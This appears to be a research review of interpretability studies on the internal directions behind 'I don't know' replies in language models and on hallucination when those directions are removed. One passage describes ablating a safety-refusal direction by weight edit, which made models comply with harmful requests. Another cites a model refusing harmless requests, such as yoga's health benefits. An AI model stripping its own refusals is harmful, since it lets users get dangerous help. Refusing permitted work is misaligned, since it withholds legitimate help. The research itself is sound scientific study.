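# The directions behind "I don't know" in language models, and what removing them costs in hallucination

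## What it means to decline for lack of knowledge, and to remove a direction

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes declines a question because it lacks the knowledge to answer it. Suppose a user asks when the basketball player Wilson Brown was born, though no such player exists. The model might reply that it has no information about anyone of that name, or it might invent a birth date, a home town and perhaps a college and draft year, and present them as fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, got both kinds of reply from Google's Gemma 2. The unaltered model declined, but it made up an answer when they strengthened an internal signal that normally accompanies familiar names.

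Since 2024, researchers have found several directions in the space of a model's internal activations that are related to whether it says "I don't know". One reason to remove such a direction is that models also decline questions they could have answered. It is unclear how many of the answers a model gives only after the removal are true and how many are fabricated.

### Abstention, hallucination and the knowledge boundary

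Abstention here means declining because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question has no determinable answer. Declining because an answer would be harmful or against policy is safety refusal. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Know Your Limits*, define abstention more broadly as any refusal to answer. They trace it to the question (which may be ambiguous, or beyond what anyone could know), to the model's knowledge, and to human values, which covers harmful requests. That definition is too broad here because it groups "I don't know" with "I won't help with that" before anyone has established that they work alike. Ferrando and colleagues make nearly the same distinction as this report, using the term "knowledge refusal" for cases where the model gives a lack of information or database access as its reason, rather than a safety concern.

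Recognising an abstention is harder than defining one. Ferrando and colleagues searched replies for stock phrases, while other researchers use a second language model to judge each reply. Both methods have trouble with replies that decline and then guess anyway. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, read 64 abstaining replies by hand and found that 35.9% went on to make specific claims about related matters. In 17.2% of the 64, some of what followed was false or referred to something that does not exist.

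A hallucination, which some authors call a confabulation, is a fluent, confident answer that is false or has no support. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues for a narrower definition, in which the answer must conflict with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. In its example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo, late in 2024, as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so the paper counts it as a factual error, not a hallucination. The distinction hardly matters for an invented name such as Wilson Brown, because nothing in the training data or in the world supports any detail about him.

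This is one reason why so many experiments use invented names. Jung and Gonen built more than 60,000 of them by recombining pieces of real terms and titles, and discarded every combination that occurs in a text collection of about 2.3 trillion tokens. Any information a model gives about the remaining names is therefore a hallucination. In terms of behaviour, invented names are also a fair stand-in for the obscure real things that users probably ask about more often. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare real concepts, compared with 0.322 for common ones. These correlations cannot establish that the same internal process produces abstention on both invented and rare concepts.

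The knowledge boundary is the line between the questions that a model can answer correctly from what it learned in training and those that it cannot. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) places a fact inside the boundary if the model answers correctly under at least one wording of the question, and outside otherwise. An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold, which the experimenter sets higher than one half.

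Nobody can try every wording, so a survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), separates the facts that some wording would bring out from the smaller set that a model gets right under every wording tested. An experimenter who labels a question "unknown" after one or two failed attempts may therefore have mislabelled it. If so, an abstention that looks correct may have withheld an answer the model had.

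### Counting the four outcomes

The model either can or cannot answer a question, and it either answers or declines. Here are invented counts for a test of 200 questions:

| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions it can answer | 90 | 10 |
| 100 questions it cannot answer | 30 | 70 |

The abstention rate is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, or 70 / (30 + 70) = 70%. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains, or 10 / (90 + 10) = 10%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses the same two formulas. The 30 in the lower left are the hallucinations. A benchmark that credits only right answers rewards guessing, because it scores these 30 hallucinations and the 70 correct abstentions equally, at zero.

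Published figures with similar names can have different denominators. The "abstention rate" in the survey by Wen and colleagues divides all declined questions by all questions, here 80 / 200 = 40%. A model that declined 40 questions in each row, regardless of what it knew, would also score 40%. Their "abstention recall" divides the declined questions in the lower row by all the questions in that row plus the answerable questions that the model got wrong, presumably because it should have declined those too. If 10 of the 90 answers in the upper row were wrong, recall would be 70 / (70 + 30 + 10), about 64%.

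Neither rate means much alone. For example, a model that declines everything has a perfect abstention rate. Among six widely used open models that Jung and Gonen tested, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers to 7.3% of queries about invented concepts and Gemma 3 12B to 73.3%. But Llama was also among the models that declined more often on real, common concepts, so part of its good score may come from a general tendency to decline. A more accurate model is not necessarily better at abstaining, either. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had the highest average accuracy, 0.81, but an abstention recall of only 0.46. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B had an accuracy of 0.78 and a recall of 0.66.

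Now suppose that someone alters the model so that it declines only 2 of the answerable questions and 20 of the others. If it still answers every question that the unmodified model answered, there are 58 newly answered questions, which the unmodified model declined. The model could have known the answer to 8 of them, and the other 50 answers are fabrications. Reporting only the fall in over-abstention, from 10% to 2%, would make the change look like a success. The proportions depend on the mix of questions. With 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, the same rates would yield 72 newly answered questions within the model's knowledge and 50 outside it.

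### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream for each token position. The residual stream begins as the token's embedding, a vector the model learned for that token. Each layer then takes the residual stream as input and adds to it twice. An attention step adds information from this and earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network adds the result of a computation on this position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the vector has 2,560 entries and passes through 36 layers. Since layers only add to the vector, what an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless a later addition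 cancels it.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, as a direction in its activation space, and that the activation vector at any position is a sum of many such contributions. Given a direction r of length one, the dot product x·r is the component of the activation x along r, a single number that measures how strongly the property is present. If abstention has such a direction, this component should be high on questions that the model declines and low on those that it answers. The hypothesis is a working assumption that has held up well for a number of properties but is not guaranteed to hold for others.

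To find the directions, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns many of them without labels. It encodes the vector x as a much longer list of activation values a₁, a₂, ..., nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x approximately as a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + b, where each dⱼ is a learned direction and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the number of nonzero values. Each value together with its direction is called a latent. Because few latents are active on any one input, a person can look through the inputs that activate a latent and guess what it tracks. Researchers described the latents for familiar and unfamiliar names this way. Raising a latent's value aⱼ by some amount is equivalent to adding that amount of dⱼ to x.

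### Computing a direction and taking it out

The other common way to a direction starts from two contrasting sets of prompts. Run the model on both, average the activations at a chosen layer and token position, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one:

r = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Here μ₊ is the mean activation on prompts that call for abstention, and μ₋ is the mean on prompts that do not. The difference-in-means direction, r, picks up every systematic difference between the two sets, including topic, length or style, which have nothing to do with abstaining. Itai and colleagues therefore wrote matched pairs, such as "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", which asks about a novel that does not exist, and the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. Their directions, each computed from only 64 pairs, changed abstention more than directions from unmatched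 datasets did.

Ablation sets the component along r to zero:

x' = x − (x·r)r

Steering adds a fixed multiple m of the direction. A positive m amplifies and a negative m subtracts:

x' = x + m r

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between ablation and steering. Let x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The component of x along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Steering with m = −3 subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (0.2, −1.4), whose component is 0.12 − 1.12 = −1. Ablation brings the component to zero for any x, but steering with a fixed m moves every activation by the same distance, so the component can stop short of zero on one question and go well past it on another.

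Ablation also has a permanent form. Each layer writes to the residual stream through weight matrices, and one can edit every such matrix W so that it can no longer write along r:

W' = W − r rᵀ W

The edit removes the component along r from each column of W, just as ablation removed it from x. For example, a column (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). The residual stream is the sum of the embeddings, the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and any output biases, so if none of these has a component along r, neither does the residual stream. The edited model therefore behaves exactly as the original does under ablation at every layer and position. Ferrando and colleagues write the formula with the factors in the opposite order because they treat activations as rows.

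The procedure comes from research on safety refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between their mean activations at every layer and at several token positions. They kept the candidate that worked best on another 32 instructions of each kind. They acknowledge that averaging two classes and adding the difference back were established techniques. They combined these with ablation throughout the network and with the weight edit, and tested the combined method on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

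Ablating the direction made the models comply with harmful requests they had refused before, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous. General abilities barely changed, though scores on one test of truthfulness fell. Arditi and colleagues qualify the claim in their title. They call the result an existence proof, acknowledge that they used heuristics to choose the vector, and allow that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later reported that directions computed separately for 11 kinds of refusal are geometrically distinct.

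### When zero is not neutral

A component of zero means that the property is absent only if the contrasting prompts also have components near zero. If answerable questions have components around 0, ablation moves the example activation from 2 to where answerable questions already are, and "removing the abstention signal" is a fair description. Subtracting 3 moves it to −1, a value that neither kind of question would normally produce. If answerable questions instead average 1.5, even ablation overshoots, because zero is well below the typical component for a question that the model answers.

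Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that the second case is the usual one, because typical activations lie far from the origin and most behaviours are normally present to some degree. They propose removing the component and adding back the average component of the contrasting class. In the example this gives (0.8, −0.6) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 0.6), whose component is 1.5. They tested this on safety refusal in ten models. In one of them, the recurrent network Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, plain ablation produced nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text. In Llama 3 8B they got the firmest control by going somewhat beyond the class average, so that average is not a perfect reference point either.

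Their evidence concerns safety refusal, but the argument also applies to abstention and affects how to interpret an experiment. If a model fabricates freely after a strong subtraction, the abstention signal may be gone, but the subtraction may also have pushed the activations to values that never occur in ordinary use. The average component along the direction on answerable questions would help distinguish these explanations, so a report that omits it leaves the question open.

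### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Researchers can connect a direction with behaviour in two ways, which support different conclusions. One is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to predict a label from the activations, such as whether a question is answerable. If the probe does well on new questions, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but later layers may not use it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out long working before they reply, often fail to abstain on unsolvable problems even though their internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable.

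An intervention tests whether the model uses a direction r. The researcher changes the component along r, lets the computation finish, and compares the replies. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the real film *When We First Met*. The unmodified model wrote in its reasoning that it recalled no such character. After they subtracted a direction at layer 19, with m = −16, it replied that Emily Lacey played her, and there is no such actress. Some computation after layer 19 must have depended on that component, which no probe could have established. The direction in that run came from harmful and harmless requests, an early hint that abstention and safety refusal overlap.

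Ablating and adding a direction also test different claims, either of which can be true without the other. If ablation stops the model from abstaining, the direction was necessary for abstention. Addition tests whether the direction is enough to cause abstention, which it is if the model then abstains on easy questions.

Interventions can mislead because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. The vectors that Ferrando and colleagues added were about twice as long as the residual-stream vector, so their comparison with ten randomly chosen latents in the same experiment is important. Itai and colleagues found that random vectors had no effect, and they flagged every setting in which more than a tenth of the replies collapsed into repetition or other broken text. They also acknowledge that counting abstentions can't distinguish a reply that states a fact the model had been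 withholding from one that makes a fact up, since their judge records only whether a reply abstains.

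## Directions that register whether a name is familiar

Ferrando and colleagues gathered predictive and causal evidence for an internal signal of whether a name is familiar. They searched Gemma 2 for sparse autoencoder latents that are active either on names the model can recall facts about or on names it cannot, then altered those latents to see whether the model's replies changed. Later work has largely confirmed that such latents exist but has raised doubts about how much the model relies on them when it abstains.

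### Sorting names into known and unknown

The names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs came from Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia. Each name had a few attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. The base model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, had to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got every one wrong. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the names in between.

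They acknowledge that these labels are noisy. A model can guess a song's genre or a city's country without having seen the name in training, and it may have learned facts about a film that none of the attributes cover. Getting two attributes right by chance is also easier with the six for films than with the three for players. Discarding names for which the model gets only one attribute right makes the two groups cleaner, but it removes many borderline names, so the results apply to fairly clear cases.

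### Scoring the latents

For each name they recorded which latents were active at its last token, the first position at which the model has read the whole name. The separation score of a latent for unknown names is the share of unknown names on which it is active minus the share of known names on which it is active. If a latent is active on 180 of 200 unknown players and 20 of 200 known ones, then

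s = 180/200 − 20/200 = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

For latents that track known names, the subtraction is reversed. The score depends only on whether a latent is active, not on how strongly.

A latent can do well on one type of name and badly on another. Here are invented scores for two latents:

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
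| Latent B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.40 |

Latent A has the higher average score but is almost useless for cities. A signal of whether the model can recall facts about a name should work for every type of name, so Ferrando and colleagues ranked latents by their lowest score across name types, which puts B above A. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, because those latents respond to much besides names.

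In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The best minimum score also rises towards the middle layers, so the latents that work across all four types are concentrated there. Gemma 2 9B has the same pattern, as does Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a separately trained set of autoencoders. The best latents in Gemma 2 2B were one for known names at layer 13 and one for unknown names at layer 15. The unknown-name latent is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*, while the known-name latent is active on Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*.

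Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested these two latents on 800 names not used to select them. They measured AUROC, the probability that a latent ranks a random known name and a random unknown name in the right order, where chance is 0.5. Averaged over the four types, it was 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent, which on its own therefore gets about a quarter of such pairs wrong.

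### Does the signal track knowledge or something simpler?

As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues took the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, which they give as August 2024, and counted how often each latent was active:

| Share of the songs on which the latent was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for unknown names | 53% | 55% | 76% |
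| Latent for known names | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The unknown-entity latent is the more active of the two in every model. But in the Gemma models, it did not activate on almost half of the songs, which the models could not have known. A new song can share its title with an older one or with a common phrase, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the titles may have appeared in the training data. The latent's inactivity is therefore weak evidence that a model knows a name.

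Another explanation is that the latents track how predictable a token is. After "Michael", the token "Jordan" is easy to predict and "Joordan" is not, so a measure of surprise would also separate famous names from obscure ones. On general web text, the correlation between a latent's activation and the probability the model had given the token was at most 0.067 in any of the three models, although tokens that activated the unknown-entity latent tended to be somewhat less probable than average. This check rules out a general measure of surprise, but it is less informative about surprise within names, because most surprising tokens in ordinary text are not parts of names and the latents are nearly always inactive on those tokens.

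### Altering the latents in the chat model

For the causal experiments, Ferrando and colleagues used the chat version of each model and turned the sentences into questions, such as who directed a given film. They counted abstentions on a test sample of 100 questions about unknown names under several conditions. In two, they added the direction of either the known-entity or the unknown-entity latent at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. In another, they removed the unknown-entity direction from the weights.

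In Gemma 2 2B, amplifying the unknown-entity latent raised abstention to nearly 100% for all four types of name. The weight edit lowered abstention sharply. Amplifying the known-entity latent lowered it only slightly, even though the same intervention made the model invent details about the fictional Wilson Brown. The difference may be because adding a "known" signal leaves the "unknown" signal in place.

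The paper compares against ten random latents, at the same layers and strengths, only for steering. It describes no similar control for the weight edit, such as removing a random direction from the weights. That control would have been useful because the drop in abstention after the weight edit is the strongest evidence that the model depends on the direction.

The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Llama 3.1 8B already abstained on a large share of the questions about unknown names, which left little room for an increase, so the researchers also tried questions about known names. Amplifying the unknown-entity latent raised abstention and the weight edit lowered it, as in Gemma. Amplifying the known-entity latent did not lower it. Of the three interventions, this one depends most on the model.

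The latents also slightly affected the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", Gemma 2 2B leans towards "yes" even when the name is unknown. Amplifying the unknown-entity latent on known names weakened the preference for "yes" over "no", and amplifying the known-entity latent on unknown names strengthened it.

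None of these experiments checked whether the new answers were true. Most were probably false, because the questions were about names for which the model had failed on every attribute. But the base model failed while completing sentences, and a chat model answering a question may recall facts that the base model did not. The experiments therefore show only that removing the direction makes Gemma answer more often. The later subtraction experiments address the ratio of recovered facts to fabrications.

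### How an unfamiliar name could block recall

An attention step has many attention heads. Each head determines how much to take from every earlier position and what to copy from there. Earlier research on factual recall found that early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy attributes from there to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the next word.

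Ferrando and colleagues confirmed this in Gemma 2 using activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with a known name, saved one activation, inserted it into a run on a prompt with an unknown name, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the known name's answer. Two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, at layers 18 and 20, mattered across the types of name. These heads extract words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" from "Kawhi Leonard", and words such as "Jamaican" and "reggae" from the song title "Boombastic".

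Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the last token of a known name reduced that attention, and adding the known-entity direction to an unknown name increased it. These tests used a strength of 100 in Gemma, a quarter or less of the strength in the abstention experiments. The researchers compared the change in average attention over 100 prompts with the change from each of ten random latents. The known-entity latent increased attention significantly more than the random latent in 10 of 10 comparisons for Gemma 2 2B, 10 for Gemma 2 9B and 7 for Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than the random latent in 9, 1 and 10 comparisons, respectively. In Gemma 2 9B, the second-ranked unknown-entity latent did so in 9 of 10.

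This mechanism explains why a model might fail to retrieve facts about an unfamiliar name, but not why it then declines to answer, since a model that retrieves nothing can still guess. The attention tests used sentence completion, which gives a model little opportunity to decline. The next section describes work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that traces how familiarity with a name affects whether the model declines.

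### Latents from the base model acting in the chat model

Base models learn only to continue text, and the habit of declining to answer comes largely from later training. The developers of Gemma 2 report that examples encouraging the model to decline improved its factuality. Yet the autoencoders in these experiments learned their directions from the base model, and Ferrando and colleagues also selected the latents using that model. They conclude that chat training probably linked declining to a familiarity signal that the base model already had.

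The weight edit is stronger evidence for this than steering, because it lowered abstention without a large artificial change to the model's activations. Neither result rules out that chat training also created new signals, because the search covered only directions from the base model.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), a small study, offers similar evidence. It compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on questions about 50 invented and 50 real things. The researchers built a direction from the model's output vocabulary by contrasting cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". The average component along this direction was 23.2 higher for real things in the base model, but 49.8 higher for invented things in the chat model. The angle between this direction and a second one, built from words that open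 a refusal, was almost identical in both versions, so chat training had apparently shifted where activations fall along an existing direction. This direction is not the unknown-entity latent, so the result is only an analogy for what happened to that latent.

### Latents that predict wrong answers

A model may recognise a name and still answer a question about it incorrectly. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched chat models for a second kind of latent. They excluded questions the model declined to answer, then compared its activations for correct and incorrect answers. They took these activations from a token just before the reply. This token always follows the question, so it can gather information about all of it.

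Here they scored each latent by the difference in its average activation, relative to the variation within each group:

t = (mean on correct − mean on wrong) / √(σ²₍correct₎/n₍correct₎ + σ²₍wrong₎/n₍wrong₎)

where σ is the standard deviation of the activation in a group and n is the number of answers in it. Unlike the separation score, t registers differences in strength between groups in which the latent is active equally often. As before, they chose latents by their worst result across the types of name.

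The best latent in Gemma 2B, an older model with 18 layers, had an AUROC of 0.732 on test questions about films, cities and songs. The test left out players because the model declined almost all questions about them. In ordinary text, the same latent is active where information is missing, for example in a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Gemma 2 9B has latents with a similar separation.

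An AUROC of 0.732 is high enough for a warning but too low for a filter that blocks wrong answers without blocking many right ones. The researchers describe no intervention on these latents, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information. If it does, it does not use it enough to prevent the wrong answers in the data, all of which the model gave instead of declining to answer.

### Steering beyond the natural range

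Ferrando and colleagues chose the strength for the abstention experiments on separate validation questions, within a range of 400 to 550 (about twice the length of the residual-stream vector). They also print Gemma 2 2B's replies at many strengths to one question, where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. The model has no knowledge of him, and without intervention it makes up an answer, Berlin. At strengths of 200, 300 and 400 it abstains. At 500, inside the chosen range, it describes him as a professional soccer player. It abstains again at 600, and from 800 to 1,000 it changes his name to Leo Barnhart. This is only one question, but strengthening the "unknown" signal evidently does not always increase abstention.

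Che and Li repeated the steering at a strength of 400 on 400 questions about unknown names. A language model judged the replies, counting a reply as an abstention only if it gave no substantive answer. By that standard, steering still raised abstention substantially, from 33.0% to 79.0%. The original phrase matching put abstention in the same steered replies at 92.3%. Some of the near-universal abstention in the first study may therefore have come from the scoring, presumably because phrase matching also counts replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

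Their main objection concerns how far the steering moves the latent. At the last token of an unknown name, its value (before the threshold below which the autoencoder sets it to zero) had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The published steering takes it to about 118. In a second experiment, on 400 new questions, they set the latent directly, at that token only:

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Abstention |
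|---|---|
| Unaltered | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, as under the published steering | 49.0% |

The change of 1.5 points within the usual range is indistinguishable from zero. The extreme value added 12 points, compared with 46 from full steering, which also changes the tokens after the name. Much of the published effect may therefore come from what the added vector does at those later tokens, where the model is about to reply, and less from a stronger signal that the name is unfamiliar.

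Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions. They took pairs in which one question concerned a known name and the other an unknown name, and copied the component from one into the other at the last token of the name. If the component accounted for the whole difference in abstention between the two groups, the fraction would be 1 in both columns:

| Component swapped | Unknown name's value copied into the known-name question | Known name's value copied into the unknown-name question |
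|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference-in-means direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference-in-means direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

For Gemma, the natural difference was 27.7 percentage points over 148 pairs, so a fraction of 0.12 is about 3 points. None of the four single-latent effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. A related test used two names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the entire residual-stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity latent recovered none.

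The method can detect effects when they exist. The researchers computed one direction from prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse, and moving the component along it to the average for refusals raised refusal by 29 points. The difference-in-means directions between known and unknown names also have sizeable effects. In Llama, giving a known name the component of an unknown one produces nearly as much abstention as an unknown name does. Giving an unknown name the component of a known one hardly reduces abstention, perhaps because other tokens or later layers carry the same information and compensate. In Gemma, this second swap has the larger effect. Familiarity seems to influence abstention in both models, through something broader than the single latent that best separates known from unknown names.

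These results do not overturn those of the weight edit, because Che and Li changed one component at one token, while the edit removes a direction at every layer and position. With their own refusal direction, setting the component to zero at one token lowered refusal by 5 points, while ablating the direction everywhere lowered refusal by 45. But the wider intervention also disrupts anything else the model does with the direction, so a sharp fall in abstention cannot establish that the signal at the name was responsible.

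### Replications in other models and with other methods

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) used their own dataset and sparse projections to find directions related to made-up facts about unknown entities. They report that a simple form of steering changes the confabulation behaviour with little disruption. In other work, detecting unfamiliar names has been easier than controlling whether a model abstains.

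The largest model in these replications is Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found that the model's best latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, again in the middle of the network. A probe reached 0.887 and a difference-in-means direction 0.859, neither reliably better than the latent. Steering with a single latent had no effect on abstention. Ablating 200 latents had a far larger effect than ablating 200 random ones, but wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. The comparison with random latents alone would therefore have made the ablation look successful. Even before ablation, the model answered only 8% of questions about supposedly known names correctly, which suggests a problem with the labels or the test and makes the result hard to generalise.

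In Gemma 2 2B, Galeone and colleagues found a latent at layer 22 that was active on 88% of invented names and on no real ones. Amplifying it up to fifty times did not change how often the model abstained. This may be partly because layer 22 comes after the two heads that extract attributes, so a change there could not affect them. Steering at layer 15 did work. Galeone and colleagues also computed a difference-in-means direction that separated invented from real things perfectly, but adding it made the model fabricate more. They computed it at the last token of the prompt, while Che and Li used the last token of the name. Invented names such as "Norlandia" may be easy to spot from their form alone, although one attention head in the same study separated obscure real things from common ones almost as well.

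An informal forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, used a different decomposition, transcoders, which approximate the feed-forward networks with sparse features. The base model gave "basketball" a probability of 3.4% as the sport of the fictional Michael Batkin. Adding the features active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin, at twice their normal strength, raised this to 12.5% and made basketball the top prediction. At five times their normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%. These 4,697 features presumably encode the fact that Jordan played basketball, so adding them transfers knowledge as well as familiarity. A better test of familiarity alone used the 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. Ablating them lowered the probability of the correct answer for Jordan by 1.8%, compared with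 an average of 7.0% when 535 random features were ablated. At least in this decomposition, recall does not depend on a small set of features shared by all familiar names.

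## Declining by default, and the familiarity signal that stops it

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, declines questions by default unless it recognises a familiar name or topic. This would explain why the model declines a question about an unfamiliar name, which failed recall alone does not explain.

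### Tracing a reply back to its causes

The researchers built a replacement model, in which 30 million sparsely active features replace Haiku's feed-forward networks. These features are much like sparse autoencoder latents. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes the method. For one prompt and one output token, an attribution graph shows which features were active and how strongly each raised or lowered the others and the output. The researchers grouped related features by hand, then altered whole groups in Haiku itself to check whether its reply changed as the graph predicted.

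### Why Haiku declines a question about Michael Batkin

Michael Batkin is an invented name. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku produced "Pickleball", a reasonable continuation because such sentences usually end with a sport. When a user asked Haiku, as the assistant, which sport Batkin plays, the reply was an apology for not finding a definitive record of such a sports figure.

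The graph for "I", the first word of the apology, contains two competing pathways. In the weaker one, features related to sport support naming a sport. The stronger one runs through a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer", which are active when the assistant questions the premise of what it was asked or says it lacks information. This group receives direct input from features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and the assistant. It also receives input from a group of "unknown name" features, which in turn receive input from the pieces of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names.

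Any chat prompt supplies the first input, and apparently any personal name supplies the second. Neither requires evidence that the name is unfamiliar, which is why the researchers call declining the default. The "unknown name" features are active on surnames in general, and their label comes from their place in the circuit rather than from the texts that activate them.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which respond to questions about people and things the model is likely to know about. This group and the Jordan features inhibit "unknown name" and "can't answer", which both fall to 10% or less of their activity for Batkin. The Jordan features and a general pathway for naming a sport then promote the reply "Basketball". For Batkin, the "known answer" group reaches only 28% of its activity for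 Jordan, and "can't answer" stays fully active.

### Turning one reply into the other

To test the circuit, the researchers held each group at a multiple of its normal activation, using negative multiples to suppress it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these probabilities for how the reply begins:

| Question about | Group altered | Strength | Most likely replies |
|---|---|---|---|
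| Batkin | None | | Start of an abstention 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" | +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, start of an abstention 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20× | Chess 88%, start of an abstention 1% |
| Jordan | None | | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20× | "Hypothetical", "Playoffs", "Underspecified" and the like 91% |
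| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20× | Start of an abstention 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20× | Basketball 99% |

All three changes to the Batkin prompt made Haiku invent an answer, usually chess. The results for Jordan are more mixed. Amplifying "can't answer" made an abstention the most likely reply, though basketball still had a third of the probability. Suppressing "known answer" made Haiku less likely to answer basketball, but the alternatives weren't clear abstentions. "Playoffs" doesn't express ignorance, and "Underspecified" comes closer but is still very different from Haiku's usual apology.

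Amplifying the "unknown name" group did not make the model abstain. The "can't answer" group stayed at about 8% of its level for Batkin, even though the graph had shown a connection from one group to the other, and amplifying more strongly broke the model before it abstained. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the replacement model may compute some things differently from Haiku. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ferrando and colleagues did raise abstention on known names by amplifying their unknown-entity latent.

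The size of the interventions also limits what they can show about a default. A feature's activation is never negative in ordinary use, so holding "known answer" at −20× reverses its inhibition of "can't answer" and pushes that feature up. If Haiku declines by default, setting "known answer" to zero should be enough to make it decline, but the reported suppressions of this group range from −5× to −20×. The researchers acknowledge that they needed strengths far above normal activations and conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The unaltered runs provide better evidence for a default, because ordinary chat features directly activate "can't answer" in them.

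### A familiar researcher and the wrong paper

The same circuit may explain how a hallucination can arise without any intervention. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, Haiku replied that it had no reliable information about a specific paper.

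In the Batson prompt, the "known answer" features identified earlier were inactive and "can't answer" was active, as for Batkin. In the Karpathy prompt, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited "unknown name" and "can't answer". Recognising the name was apparently enough to stop Haiku from declining, whether or not it could recall a paper. Once it had begun to answer, a famous deep learning paper was a reasonable guess.

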